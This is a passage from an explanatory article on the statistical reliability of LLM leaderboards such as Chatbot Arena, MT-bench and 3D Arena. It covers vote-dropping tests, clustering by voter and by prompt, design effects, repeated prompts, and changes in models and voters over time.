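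The Webdev numbers are also inconsistent. In the main results, dropping 18 votes was enough to put the runner-up ahead. The old leader should therefore have lost sole first place after at most 18 votes, rather than 160. The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of votes, which might explain the difference, but the number remains uncertain in the best evidence for this view.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports a different result for the same release, where changing the leader took 179 dropped votes but only 12 reversed ones. That is odd because reversing a vote should have about the same effect as dropping two, and in the paper's other datasets the ratio of dropped to reversed votes was between 1.5 and 2.

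### Dropping, adding and reversing votes

Their framework uses the same estimates of each vote's influence to choose which votes to drop, add or reverse. On the Chatbot Arena release, it changed the leader by dropping 5 votes, reversing 3 or adding 9. Huang and colleagues had already changed the leader by dropping 2, so the count depends partly on the search method. Added votes also matter in practice, because other researchers have found that a few hundred planted votes can move models up or down the leaderboard.

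Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set the stricter goal of moving the lower model's entire interval above the higher model's. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, dropping 2 votes changed the order and dropping 19 met the stricter goal. Across their datasets and types of change, the stricter goal took 13 times as many votes on average as changing the order did.

This doesn't mean that 19 votes separate a tie from a trustworthy result. The main reason is that a confidence interval assumes the remaining votes are a fair sample, so it loses its usual meaning once someone has removed votes because of who won. The search also chose the pair closest to meeting the goal, and 19 votes could be enough only if at least one of the models had few votes, probably a few hundred at most.

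The ranking as a whole was much more stable than first place. Reversing the 30 most influential votes on Chatbot Arena changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. Removing one influential model and all its votes, 6.2% of the total, changed the ranking more. It moved 28 of the other models, one of them by ten places. Some of that movement is chance, because the remaining models lose votes, but some may arise because the Bradley-Terry formula does not fit the votes exactly. If the formula were exactly right, removing a model would change the estimated gaps between the others only by chance.

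### What random votes do

Worst-case votes are rare by design, so it is useful to know what ordinary carelessness would do. Zhao and colleagues took the same Chatbot Arena release and replaced a share of the votes with random ones, as if some visitors had clicked without reading. They followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
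| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, the Llama model rose five places above its original rank and another of the three models fell five places. The Llama model fell two places with only 5% random votes, which suggests that these moves were due to chance.

Like other careless votes, random ones mostly narrow the gaps between models. If random votes replace 10% of the votes, a 60% win rate becomes 59% and a 70% win rate becomes 68%. But replacing votes also adds chance error, which for evenly matched models is a little under half of the original standard error. In a crowded part of the leaderboard, this added error may well be enough to move a model five places.

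Zhao and colleagues don't report intervals for these ranks, so their experiment doesn't show that the models moved further than the intervals would allow. Together, the three models appeared in less than 10% of the votes, which made their scores easier to change. The result is a good reason not to take a five-place difference in the middle of the table too seriously, but it is less worrying for a model with many votes and a clear lead.

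### Dropping a whole voter

All these tests treat each vote as something that could go missing on its own. The worst-case search can drop 60 votes in which someone chose A and keep the 40 in which the same person chose B, and it is hard to think of a real event that would do this. All of a person's votes could easily be missing, though, if a filter flagged their account or they never heard of the site.

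To test this, an arena would add up the a_t values for each person:

A_g = sum of a_t over all votes by voter g

It would then drop the people with the largest totals and refit the scores. In the example, dropping the voter removes 60 votes for A and 40 for B, so A's margin falls by 20. That one person could account for all of A's 5,010 to 4,990 lead, even though thousands of other people voted.

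The sum of the squared A_g values is the cluster-robust variance, apart from the small correction G/(G - 1). Dropping one voter should therefore move the lead by no more than about one cluster-robust standard error, but this approximation can fail badly for heavy voters, so the exact refit matters. In the earlier example, dropping the person who cast 500 of the 600 votes erases a lead of nearly five cluster-robust standard errors.

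This test could give Arena information that its published intervals don't. One voter can erase a lead that the plain interval shows to be clear, although two votes can't. In the same example, a lead of nearly 12 plain standard errors depended on a single person's votes.

MT-bench might also look less secure under this test. Dropping 92 votes changed its leader, and two average voters cast more than that, since its 58 voters averaged 58 votes each. Dropping any two voters would probably have less effect than dropping those 92 votes, because their votes wouldn't all favor the leader, but we would have to refit the model to know how much less.

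Neither Huang and colleagues nor Oyarhoseini and colleagues remove all the votes cast by a particular person. Oyarhoseini and colleagues have a formula for removing a group of votes at once, which they use to remove all the votes on one model. It would work equally well for one person's votes, and the older Arena release that identifies 13,383 voters has the data needed to try this.

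## How much repeated voters widen the intervals

Clustering by voter widens a model's interval more when the same people cast more votes on that model and when those votes lean more strongly the same way, which is measured by the intra-voter correlation, r. The effect of repeated voters ranges from negligible on some leaderboards to making the published intervals several times too narrow on others.

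### The design effect for one model

Suppose an arena has K models of about equal strength and shows every pair equally often. Every win probability is then close to 1/2, and the matrix H becomes simple enough to invert by hand. Take one model's centered score, meaning its score relative to the average of all the models. Its error is approximately

(4/n) × (1 - 1/K) × (sum of the residuals on the model's n votes)

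with each residual measured from the model's side, so that a win counts as +1/2 and a loss as -1/2. Votes between two other models don't appear. If B beats C, B's score rises and C's falls by the same amount, so the average stays put and so does A. In a less balanced field those votes have a small effect on A through its opponents' scores.

The interval therefore depends on how much the sum of the residuals varies. Let v be the variance of one residual, about 1/4. If all n votes are independent, the variance of the sum is nv. If one voter cast several of them, each pair of that person's votes also contributes a covariance, which is rv by the definition of r. A voter with m_g votes on the model has m_g(m_g - 1) such pairs, counting each in both orders, so

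variance of the sum = nv + rv × (sum over voters of m_g(m_g - 1))

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) writes the clustered standard error for test questions in the same form, as the ordinary variance plus the products of residuals within each cluster. Dividing by nv gives

design effect = 1 + (m - 1)r, where m = (sum of m_g²)/(sum of m_g)

So m is the number of votes a voter cast on the model, averaged over the model's votes rather than over its voters. Someone who cast 50 votes on the model counts 50 times in this average, while someone who cast one vote counts once.

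With random pairs, each vote has a 2/K chance of including any particular model. If a voter casts V votes in total, each vote on our model comes with 2(V - 1)/K others on average, so

design effect = 1 + 2r(V - 1)/K

When some people vote more than others, V has to be the vote-weighted average too. Here is what the formula gives for voters who cast 100 votes each, with r = 0.1:

| Models in the arena | m | Design effect | Standard error compared with the naive one |
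|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.09 times |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.40 | 1.18 times |
| 20 | 10.9 | 1.99 | 1.41 times |
| 10 | 20.8 | 2.98 | 1.73 times |

In the sample output from LMArena's ranking package, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval extends 6.5 points to either side. A design effect of 1.2 would increase that to 7.1 points, which few readers would notice, while a design effect of 2.98 would increase it to 11.2.

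Using the simple average number of votes per voter can hide nearly all of this widening. Suppose 3,000 people cast two votes each and 40 people cast 100 each, on ten models. The average is 3.3 votes per voter, which would give a design effect of about 1.05. But the 40 heavy voters cast 4,000 of the 10,000 votes, so V is 41 and the design effect is 1.8.

### Small arenas, category boards and new models

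The 2/K in the formula is the share of a voter's votes that include the model. Anything that raises this share makes the interval less trustworthy. A short list of models is the most obvious cause, but there are others.

An arena can also raise the design effect for one model by showing that model more often, as many do with new releases. If a new model appears in 30% of votes during its first week, and the typical vote comes from someone who casts 100 votes that week, its design effect is about 4 at r = 0.1. The naive interval is then half as wide as it should be, even if the arena has 100 models. Kovuru and Jannu's design for CoArena draws each system with a weight proportional to 1/sqrt(n + 4), where n is its number of votes so far, so a newcomer with no votes is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as a system with 1,000. This is a sensible way to learn about the newcomer quickly, but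 the extra votes shrink its interval less than the naive formula implies if a few regulars cast them.

The effect of repeated voters is harder to judge on category boards. In 2024, coding accounted for about a fifth of the votes LMSYS had collected (280,000 of 1.5 million). If every voter had spent that same share of their votes on coding, each would have had far fewer votes on the coding board than on the main one, so clustering would have mattered less there.

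Repeated voters can widen the intervals more on a category board than on the main board when heavy voters specialize in that category. If 980 casual voters cast three votes each, with a fifth of those votes on coding, and 20 programmers cast 150 votes each, all on coding, then V is about 77 on the main board and about 126 on the coding board. The coding board probably has a higher r as well, because a programmer who likes terse code will apply that preference to every prompt. It also has fewer voters to average over, which also makes the cluster-robust formula less reliable.

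### What random pairs and random sides protect

Some voting habits don't make the naive intervals too narrow, however often a person votes. Suppose a voter picks the left-hand answer 80% of the time when two models are equally good. Each model then wins 80% of the time on the left and 20% of the time on the right. If the site picks the sides at random for each vote, a model's chance of winning is 50% every time, and the result of one vote doesn't help predict the next. The residuals are uncorrelated even though the voter is very predictable. Such habits still pull win rates toward 50%, but the naive interval already accounts for the noise.

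In practice, wins can split almost evenly between the two positions, as they did on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 of its decisive French-language votes, and the model in the first position won 49.94% of them. This doesn't prove that individual voters have no position habits, since those who favor the first position and those who favor the second could cancel out. Assigning models to positions at random would protect the scores in either case.

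A voter who likes model A's tone will favor it whichever side it appears on and against most opponents. Random pairing limits how many of that voter's votes involve A, but those votes still tend to favor A. Random pairing also makes the people who judge A a fair sample of the site's voters, weighted by how much they vote.

Compar:IA has less of this protection because only 72% of the votes in the study came from randomly drawn pairs. Another 19% came from a mode in which users choose the two models themselves, so a user who is curious about one model can include it in every comparison. That model then appears in all of the user's votes instead of a share 2/K of them, and 20 such votes per person give a design effect of 2.9 at r = 0.1, however many models the site offers.

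Random pairing doesn't protect estimates of style effects from the influence of repeated voters. Almost any two answers differ in length or formatting, so a voter's taste for bold text can influence nearly every vote they cast. In the largest of their fits, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, with an interval from 8.8% to 13.6%. They computed this interval by resampling individual votes and warned that the method can't account for repeated users. They also tried resampling whole weeks, which they said is no substitute for clustering by user.

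The interval for bold text would probably still exclude zero after clustering by voter. Its standard error would have to be about five times larger for the interval to reach zero, which takes a V of roughly 260 at r = 0.1. The result for headings is less secure. In the fit with formatting alone, headings were associated with 9.1% higher odds, but a standard error only 1.5 times larger would bring zero inside the interval, which takes a V of about 14 at the same r.

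How much repeated voters widen the interval for the gap between two models depends on how voters' tastes for the two models are correlated. If voters who like one model also tend to like the other, as might happen with two versions from the same company, their tastes partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If one model is terse and the other is chatty, voters who favor the first will tend to disfavor the second, and the gap is less certain than either score's design effect suggests.

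### How concentrated the votes are

The average number of votes per person on Chatbot Arena barely changed in the site's early days. According to Arena (2024), the site collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, or 2.8 per address. By January 2024, LMSYS counted 2.7 votes per user. These averages aren't enough to calculate V, which also depends on how much the number of votes varies from person to person.

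An older public release comes closer. LMSYS (2023) published 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023 with anonymized user IDs. According to the description of the dataset, *chatbot_arena_conversations*, they came from 13,000 internet addresses, about 2.5 conversations per address. Gârbacea and colleagues found 115 people in these data with at least 25 votes, who averaged 59 different prompts each, with a maximum of 380. If those people rarely reused a prompt, they cast about a fifth of all the votes.

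That is enough to set bounds on V. It is smallest, at about 17, if the other heavy voters were all equally active, and largest, at about 60, if a few of them came close to the maximum of 380. So the average vote came from someone who cast at least 17 votes, compared with an average of 2.5 votes per voter.

With 20 models and r = 0.1, the design effect is between 1.16 and 1.59, so the correct standard errors are 8% to 26% larger than the naive ones. This correction is noticeable but would not change the order of a leaderboard.

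Voting is heavier on 3D Arena, where people compare AI-made 3D objects. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports 123,243 votes by 8,096 users on 19 models, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. About 62% of users cast 10 votes or fewer, 35% cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% cast more than 50. Ebert takes this as a sign of broad participation rather than concentration among a few "super voters".

These are shares of users, but the intervals depend on shares of votes. The 3.7% is about 300 people, and the published figures are consistent with them casting anywhere from 12% to 65% of the votes.

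As a rough estimate, suppose the lightest group averaged 5 votes and the middle group 22. The top 300 must then have averaged about 120, and V is at least 48. At r = 0.1, the design effect for one model would be at least 1.5, so the correct standard errors would be at least 22% larger than the naive ones. Differences in vote counts within the three groups would make the design effect larger still.

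3D Arena also has a fraud filter that affects the correlation. It flags users whose votes differ from the community consensus so much that chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100,000 times, and it has flagged 31 accounts. A sincere voter with unusual tastes could fail this test by voting enough. If most people side with the consensus 70% of the time and one person does so 60% of the time, that person will typically fail after about 400 votes. Dropping such accounts would lower both V and r, but it would also remove real dissenters from the population the scores describe.

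Arena's figures may have changed a lot since 2024, when it had a small fraction of its present 9.2 million text votes. Its newer practice of interrupting ordinary chats with a comparison could raise V, because the people who chat most will see the most comparisons. Still, the main leaderboard's intervals would be half as wide as they should be only if votes were extremely concentrated. With 100 models in circulation and r = 0.1, V would have to be about 1,500, meaning that the typical vote came from someone who had cast about 1,500 votes.

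### How strongly one person's votes lean the same way

A value of r = 0.1 implies that voters have quite strong personal tastes. Suppose each voter has a personal score for each model, drawn independently from a bell curve centered on the model's public score. These personal scores would need a standard deviation of roughly 140 Elo points to produce a correlation of 0.1. About one voter in six would then rate a given model more than 140 points above its public score.

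The best measurements of this widening come from small panels. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology read pairs of short stories written from the same premise. Each reader judged 20 pairs for each of three matchups: DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 at each of two levels of reasoning effort against GPT-4o. They chose the better story overall and on five qualities such as empathy and engagement, and could not call a tie. This gives 18 comparisons with 140 votes each.

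If the 140 votes are treated as independent, 11 of the 18 intervals exclude an even split. Resampling the story pairs, which allows for some pairs having an obvious winner, reduces that number to 10. Resampling the readers instead reduces it to 5, as does a random-effects fit that allows for clustering by both story pair and reader. For these readers, almost all the added uncertainty came from differences between people.

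GPT-5 at high effort won 62.9% of the overall votes against GPT-4o. The interval from the random-effects fit runs from 46% to 81%, which includes 50%, the value for evenly matched models. The naive interval is narrower, from about 55% to 70%, and makes the result look like a clear win.

Over all 60 pairs, the seven readers chose the reasoning model between 37% and 80% of the time. Chance would typically move a reader's share by about 6 percentage points, so these are real differences in taste. The intervals widen because each reader differed from the others in a consistent direction. The readers also agreed with each other barely more often than coin tosses would, but low agreement alone doesn't widen the intervals, because people who often disagree can still cast independent votes.

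The random-effects fit estimates how much readers differed in their log-odds of picking the reasoning model. The median variance over the 18 comparisons was 0.38, which implies a correlation of about 0.075 between two votes by the same reader. With 20 votes per reader, that gives a design effect of 2.4 before allowing for the story pairs. Seven readers are too few to estimate the variance precisely. The 18 estimates ranged from 0.04 to 1.02, which correspond to correlations of about 0.01 to 0.16.

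### Asking the same person twice

Showing people the same two answers again also puts a ceiling on r, because votes on different prompts can't be more closely related, on average, than two votes on identical answers. If the two sides win equally often overall and a person repeats their choice with probability a, the correlation between the two votes is 2a - 1, so r can't be higher than that.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated one comparison for each of 12 raters, unannounced and with the sides reshuffled, and 8 gave the same answer both times. This gives an estimated correlation of 0.33, but 12 repeats are far too few to rely on. The result is compatible both with raters answering at random and with raters repeating their answers 85% of the time.

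A larger test points to the same range. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this puts the ceiling on r at about 0.36. The same 68% agreement would be expected if everyone had a settled preference about each pair and each vote matched it 80% of the time.

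People were less consistent on choices they had first marked as only slightly better, so the study dropped those choices from its later tests. Close calls are common at the top of a leaderboard, so a single vote there may be noisier, and r lower, than in a contest between very different answers. Repeated voters would then widen the intervals less, because votes from people who are unsure are closer to independent draws, although each vote is less informative about quality.

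The ceiling is well above the likely value of r because people can also repeat their judgments when one answer is better. *StrideWorld* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, asked ten raters about visible facts, such as whether two routes through a scene ended at the same place. In one part of the study, 95 of 100 repeated judgments were identical. But different raters also agreed with each other 92% of the time, so hardly any of that consistency was specific to the individual rater. Learning about r from a repeat test therefore requires comparing how often people agree with themselves to how often they agree with others.

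### Why panels exaggerate the problem for large arenas

Clustering is worst when a panel of a few people judges the same few models over and over. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people cast 2,696 votes on videos from six models. If they shared the work equally, each cast about 385 votes, and m is about 129. At r = 0.1, the design effect is nearly 14. Even at r = 0.01, a correlation too small to notice by looking at the votes, it is 2.3.

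The published intervals for that ranking come from resampling prompts, so they don't include this uncertainty. Inbasekar and colleagues report three clearly separated tiers of models. The tiers may well be real, but we can't tell from the intervals whether another seven people would have produced the same ones.

More votes from the same panel would narrow the intervals only up to a limit. If G equally active people keep voting, the information about each model approaches that of G/r independent votes. At r = 0.1, seven people can never be worth more than 70 independent votes per model, while the 90,051 people who had voted on Chatbot Arena by January 2024 could in principle be worth about 900,000. The limit for a given model is lower because many of those people never saw it, but on a large arena the number of votes will usually restrict the information more than the number of voters does.

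The panel's r is probably too high for an arena as well. In the story study, all 20 votes in each comparison were between the same two models, so a reader's taste for both models affected every vote that reader cast. On an arena the opponent changes, so only the reader's taste for the model being rated carries over from vote to vote. If readers' tastes for the two models were unrelated, the 0.075 from the story study would drop to about 0.04 against varied opponents. Arena prompts also vary much more than short-story premises, and a person who wants spare prose in fiction may want thorough answers about taxes.

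But r may not be lower, because the story panel worked from written definitions of the qualities it was judging, while arena voters use whatever standards they like, and some are fans of a particular company. So 0.04 is a reasonable guess, and 0.1 is a cautious one. At 0.04, the correct standard errors for the 2023 Chatbot Arena release would be only 3% to 11% larger than the naive ones.

The correlation r could be measured from the public data instead of guessed. For every pair of votes that one voter cast on the same model, we would multiply the two residuals from that model's side. The average of these products across all voters, divided by the average squared residual, gives r. The 115 heaviest voters in the 2023 release alone provide roughly 39,000 such pairs, enough to estimate a correlation near zero with a standard error of about 0.005.

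A search found no such measurement and no clustered refit for either the 2023 release or PRISM, the dataset in LMArena's notebook on voter patterns. The 2023 data come from an arena with 20 models and an early crowd of enthusiasts, so a V computed from them wouldn't apply to Arena today. The r might still apply, since there is no obvious reason for people's tastes to have become much more or less consistent.

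## Repeated and similar prompts

Two votes can also be correlated because they share a prompt. Suppose model A beats model B in 90% of votes on coding prompts, which make up a quarter of the total, and in 50% of the rest, so A wins 60% overall. If two strangers submit the same coding prompt, A will probably win both votes. Each residual is +0.3 on average, so both tend to be positive.

For two models, the correlation between votes on the same prompt is

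r_prompt = (variance of the win rate across prompts)/(p(1 - p))

where p is the overall win rate. In the example it is 0.03/0.24, or 0.125.

### How far prompts move win rates

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 53.3% of the comparisons on film recommendations, 66.7% on poetry, 73.3% on SQL queries and 96.7% on programming games in Python. On the Elo scale, its lead was about 23 points for films and 585 for Python games.

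With only 30 prompts per topic, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the difference between films and Python games is more than four standard errors. The judge may have favored GPT-4, a closely related model, but a bias of the same size on every topic wouldn't explain why the topics differ.

The published win rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points across topics, after subtracting the variation that 30 prompts would produce by chance. That gives a correlation of about 0.08 between two votes on the same topic. LMSYS chose these topics to show a contrast, so 0.08 may be too high for topics in general. Votes on the same prompt should be more strongly correlated than votes that only share a topic.

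Human votes also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley-Terry score for each chatbot on that prompt. They then predicted 41,507 Chatbot Arena votes held out from the training data. The ordinary leaderboard gave better predictions than blind guessing, and switching to the prompt-specific scores brought a further improvement several times as large. Some of that gain may come from predicting which prompts lead to ties, but a gain this large would be unlikely if prompts made little difference.

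### When a shared prompt makes the interval too narrow

None of this is a problem if every vote has its own randomly drawn prompt. Some prompts favor one model, but that variation is then part of each vote's random error, which the usual interval already includes.

Repeated prompts can be harmless. Suppose 2% of an arena's visitors always type "hi", independently of one another. Each new vote has the same 2% chance of being on a greeting, and greetings have a 2% weight in the score being estimated. The votes are therefore still independent draws from the site's mix of prompts, even though those on "hi" have something in common. The same is true when two unrelated people both ask about Python.

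The interval becomes too narrow when a single chance event puts many votes on one prompt. For example, a riddle might spread on social media when another riddle that favored a different model could have spread instead. If 100 of a new model's first 1,000 votes are on one such riddle and their residuals have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 2, so the correct standard error is 1.4 times the plain one.

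### How often prompts recur on Arena

LMSYS grouped the prompts by similarity of meaning to see how varied they were, and found 600 topic clusters. The largest, poetry writing, held about 1% of the prompts, and most of the others held less than 0.5%. This is good evidence that no single subject dominates the leaderboard, but it doesn't show how often people submit the same prompt.

Some prompts recurred very often. In May 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a limit on the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 in all and mostly greetings. The site keeps 25 occurrences of each and drops the rest, which removed about 8.6% of the votes. Before the limit, those prompts must have occurred more than 100 times each on average.

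This limit nearly eliminates the problem of identical prompts on a large leaderboard. With 100 models shown equally often and 25 votes per prompt, each model appears on average only once every two prompts. Even if every prompt on the site occurred 25 times, a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of only 1.05. But the limit probably doesn't catch rewordings of the same riddle, because each wording would count as a separate prompt.

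Arena said in June 2026 that about 80% of its daily queries were new. The figure doesn't appear in the company's announcement from that month, Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months*. The closest first-hand measurement is in Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, published in April 2025, which covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024.

The study converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar these lists were. A prompt counted as new if its similarity to every earlier prompt was below 0.7, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. By this measure, about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike anything from a previous day. When the comparison included earlier prompts from the same day, the share of new prompts fell to 65%. Leaving out prompts that the same person had repeated that day raised it to 80%,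 which may be where the 2026 figure comes from. (One sentence in the study gives 65% as the share already seen, but this contradicts the rest of the calculation.)

The move from 65% to 80% implies that about 19% of comparisons were same-day repeats by the same person. People asked a question, voted, and then tried it on two more models. Arena calls this encouraging because it spreads a prompt over different pairs of models and makes a person's votes more consistent. But those votes share a voter and a prompt, so they are a poor substitute for votes by different people on different prompts. Random pairing reduces this problem by making it unlikely that the same model appears twice.

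The other repeats were largely greetings, which made up 2.1% of the data, and questions that people use to expose models' mistakes, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The share of new prompts dropped in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and many visitors asked the strawberry question. Repeated prompts may therefore affect a new model's early votes more than they affect votes overall.

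The 75% figure is also probably too high. The study looked for matches only within its own data, so a prompt that was common in 2023 could count as new in May 2024. Zhao and colleagues noted that the site had passed two million votes by October 2024, so the 355,575 comparisons were probably only a sample of the period's votes, which would miss some matches. A prompt that counts as new may also test the same thing as an earlier one. Two requests for different Python games might fall below the 0.7 threshold, yet GPT-4 would probably beat Llama-2-70b on both.

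### Grouping by voter and prompt together

Arena voters write their own prompts, so grouping votes by voter also captures much of the dependence between votes on repeated or similar prompts. If one person submits the same riddle ten times, or ten different coding questions, all ten votes are in that person's cluster. Grouping by voter misses only the dependence between votes from different people who submit the same prompt.

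Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, extended the cluster-robust variance to groups that overlap in this way. Their method covers logistic regression, so it also works for a Bradley-Terry fit:

two-way variance = V_voter + V_prompt - V_both

V_voter is the usual cluster-robust variance with votes grouped by voter, and V_prompt is the same calculation with votes grouped by prompt. For V_both, votes are in the same group only if they share both voter and prompt. Adding V_voter and V_prompt counts the dependence between such votes twice, so the formula subtracts V_both.

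Suppose models A and B split eight votes evenly, so every residual is +0.5 or -0.5. One person votes for A three times, twice on a riddle and once on a poem. A second person votes for A on the same riddle. Four other people each cast one vote for B, on four other prompts.

| Votes grouped by | Residuals added within groups, then squared | Standard error of the gap, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 123 |
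| Voter | 3.5 | 162 |
| Prompt | 3.5 | 162 |
| Voter and prompt, two-way | 3.5 + 3.5 - 2.5 = 4.5 | 184 |

The figure of 2.5 comes from grouping votes by both voter and prompt. Grouping by voter alone misses the link between the votes of the two people who asked the riddle. The standard errors omit the small correction for the number of groups.

If no two people share a prompt, V_prompt equals V_both and the two cancel, leaving V_voter. Grouping by voter is then enough, however often people repeat their own prompts. It is also nearly enough if different people share prompts but their votes on those prompts rarely involve the same model. This is probably true of Arena's main leaderboard, given the limit of 25. The two-way formula would be more useful for a new model in its first week, if the site also groups different wordings of the same riddle.

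The formula requires many voters and many prompts, and a large number of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Because it involves a subtraction, it can give a negative variance in a small dataset.

### Eighty questions and 3,355 votes

MT-bench is a set of test questions for chatbots, and its human voters judged answers to prompts they hadn't written. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories, including writing, math, coding and the humanities. They collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to judge at least 20 questions each.

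Huang and colleagues had to drop 92 of MT-bench's votes to change the leader. But all 3,355 votes cover only 80 questions, or about 42 votes per question. Each vote compares two of six models, so any given model appears in about 14 of those 42. Its answer is the same text each time, so one unusually good or bad answer affects all 14 votes. On an arena, the model would normally write a new answer for each vote.

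Each model has about 1,100 votes, and the average voter cast 58 votes in all. If votes by the same person and votes on the same question both have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is approximately

1 + 0.1 × (2 × 57/6) + 0.1 × (2 × 41/6) = 4.3

A model's 1,100 votes provide about as much information as 260 independent ones, so the correct standard error is about twice the one that assumes independence. More votes from the same people on the same questions would help only a little. At these correlations, even unlimited votes would provide no more information than about 340 independent ones per model.

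The correlation between votes on the same question may well be higher than 0.1. Zheng and colleagues found that two people judging the same answers to a first question agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie. If the stronger model won 80% of the votes in every pairing, independent votes would agree only 68% of the time, and the extra agreement would imply a correlation of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide, because the real pairings were a mix of close and lopsided ones. The correlation would be lower for votes that share only one of the two models.

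This makes GPT-4's first place on MT-bench look less secure. The 92 dropped votes imply that its lead over Claude-v1 was very roughly two to three and a half plain standard errors. If the correct standard error is twice as large, the lead is between one and 1.75 standard errors, which could be chance. GPT-4 may still have been the better model, but the vote-dropping test can't establish that, because it only measures the effect of removing some of the votes on these 80 questions, not how the models would do on another 80.

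The choice of questions affected the results. GPT-4's average win rate was 76.6% in science and technology and 49.3% in reasoning. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 24 percentage points in science and technology, but by only about one point in coding. Zheng and colleagues attribute the small gap in coding partly to a few hard questions that both models failed. Each category had ten questions, so replacing two or three could noticeably change its result.

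### Intervals for a panel of AI judges

When AI systems judge, the same few judges usually see every prompt, so grouping by prompt is natural. In OSCAR, the ranking method for AI judges, Liu and colleagues use the cluster-robust variance with each prompt as a cluster. From this they calculate an interval for the log-odds that one model beats another, then convert its endpoints into win probabilities.

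The method was tested on simulated data with eight models and five judges. All five judges saw the same two answers to each prompt, and a shared random disturbance made their verdicts on that prompt lean the same way. In 100 simulations at each dataset size, from 1,000 to 10,000 judgments, the 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. Treating the judgments as independent reduced coverage to between 82.8% and 84.1%, about what intervals 30% too narrow would give.

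Grouping by prompt didn't help when the formula for the win probabilities was wrong. The simulated judges also favored certain positions, lengths and model families. With a simpler fit that ignored these biases, the grouped intervals contained the true value only 55.3% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36.3% with 10,000. Coverage fell because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values as the number of judgments grew. When Liu and colleagues removed the biases from the simulation, coverage for the simpler fit's grouped intervals reached 95.6%.

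The guarantee behind OSCAR's intervals assumes independent prompts and a fixed panel of judges, so the intervals allow for new prompts but not new judges. This is reasonable for someone who will keep using the same five AI judges. MT-bench's human votes need the two-way formula, because OSCAR's method would leave out the differences between the 58 voters.

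## Changes in models, voters and pairings over time

Adding last year's votes to this year's makes a leaderboard more precise only if both sets measure the same differences between models, a requirement called stability. Grouping votes by voter or prompt doesn't help when stability fails, because even independent votes would measure the wrong differences.

Suppose models A and C never meet. Last year, A faced model B and won 60% of the votes. B's developer then made it 50 points stronger without changing its name, and this year C faces B and also wins 60%. C is therefore 50 points better than A, but the Bradley-Terry fit rates them equally, at 70 points above B.

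The 95% interval for the gap between A and C extends 31 points on either side of zero with 1,000 votes on each pair, and 3 points with 100,000. Neither interval includes the true gap of 50 points, and more votes only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Same name, different model

In April 2025 Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was also adding the publicly released version. Under its 2026 policy, Arena requires a company that lists a model before public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

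A model's votes can also become outdated after it is listed. On July 12, 2026, Arena recalculated claude-fable-5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after July 1. Its changelog gave no reason. In August it switched the scores of two Cosmos3 image models from versions hosted by fal.ai to the models' own endpoints. Dropping old votes is right if they were cast on a different system, but having fewer votes makes the scores less precise. The new claude-fable-5 scores initially used less than two weeks of votes, although the model had been on most of those leaderboards for a month.

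### Harsher voters, different prompts

The way people vote can change even when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes between fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the period.

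New voters can't be the whole explanation, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same internet address. A few heavy voters can't fully explain the rise either, because leaving out the most active 1% of addresses, which cast 22% of the votes, only reduced the trend to 1.65 points a month.

Preferences between models were steadier. In 2024, voters who picked a winner picked the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no trend over the year. This is some evidence that the order of the models was stable, but the figure is an average over many pairs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes in individual pairs could cancel out. The interval for the change over that period runs from -1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a shift of about 15 Elo points in either direction.

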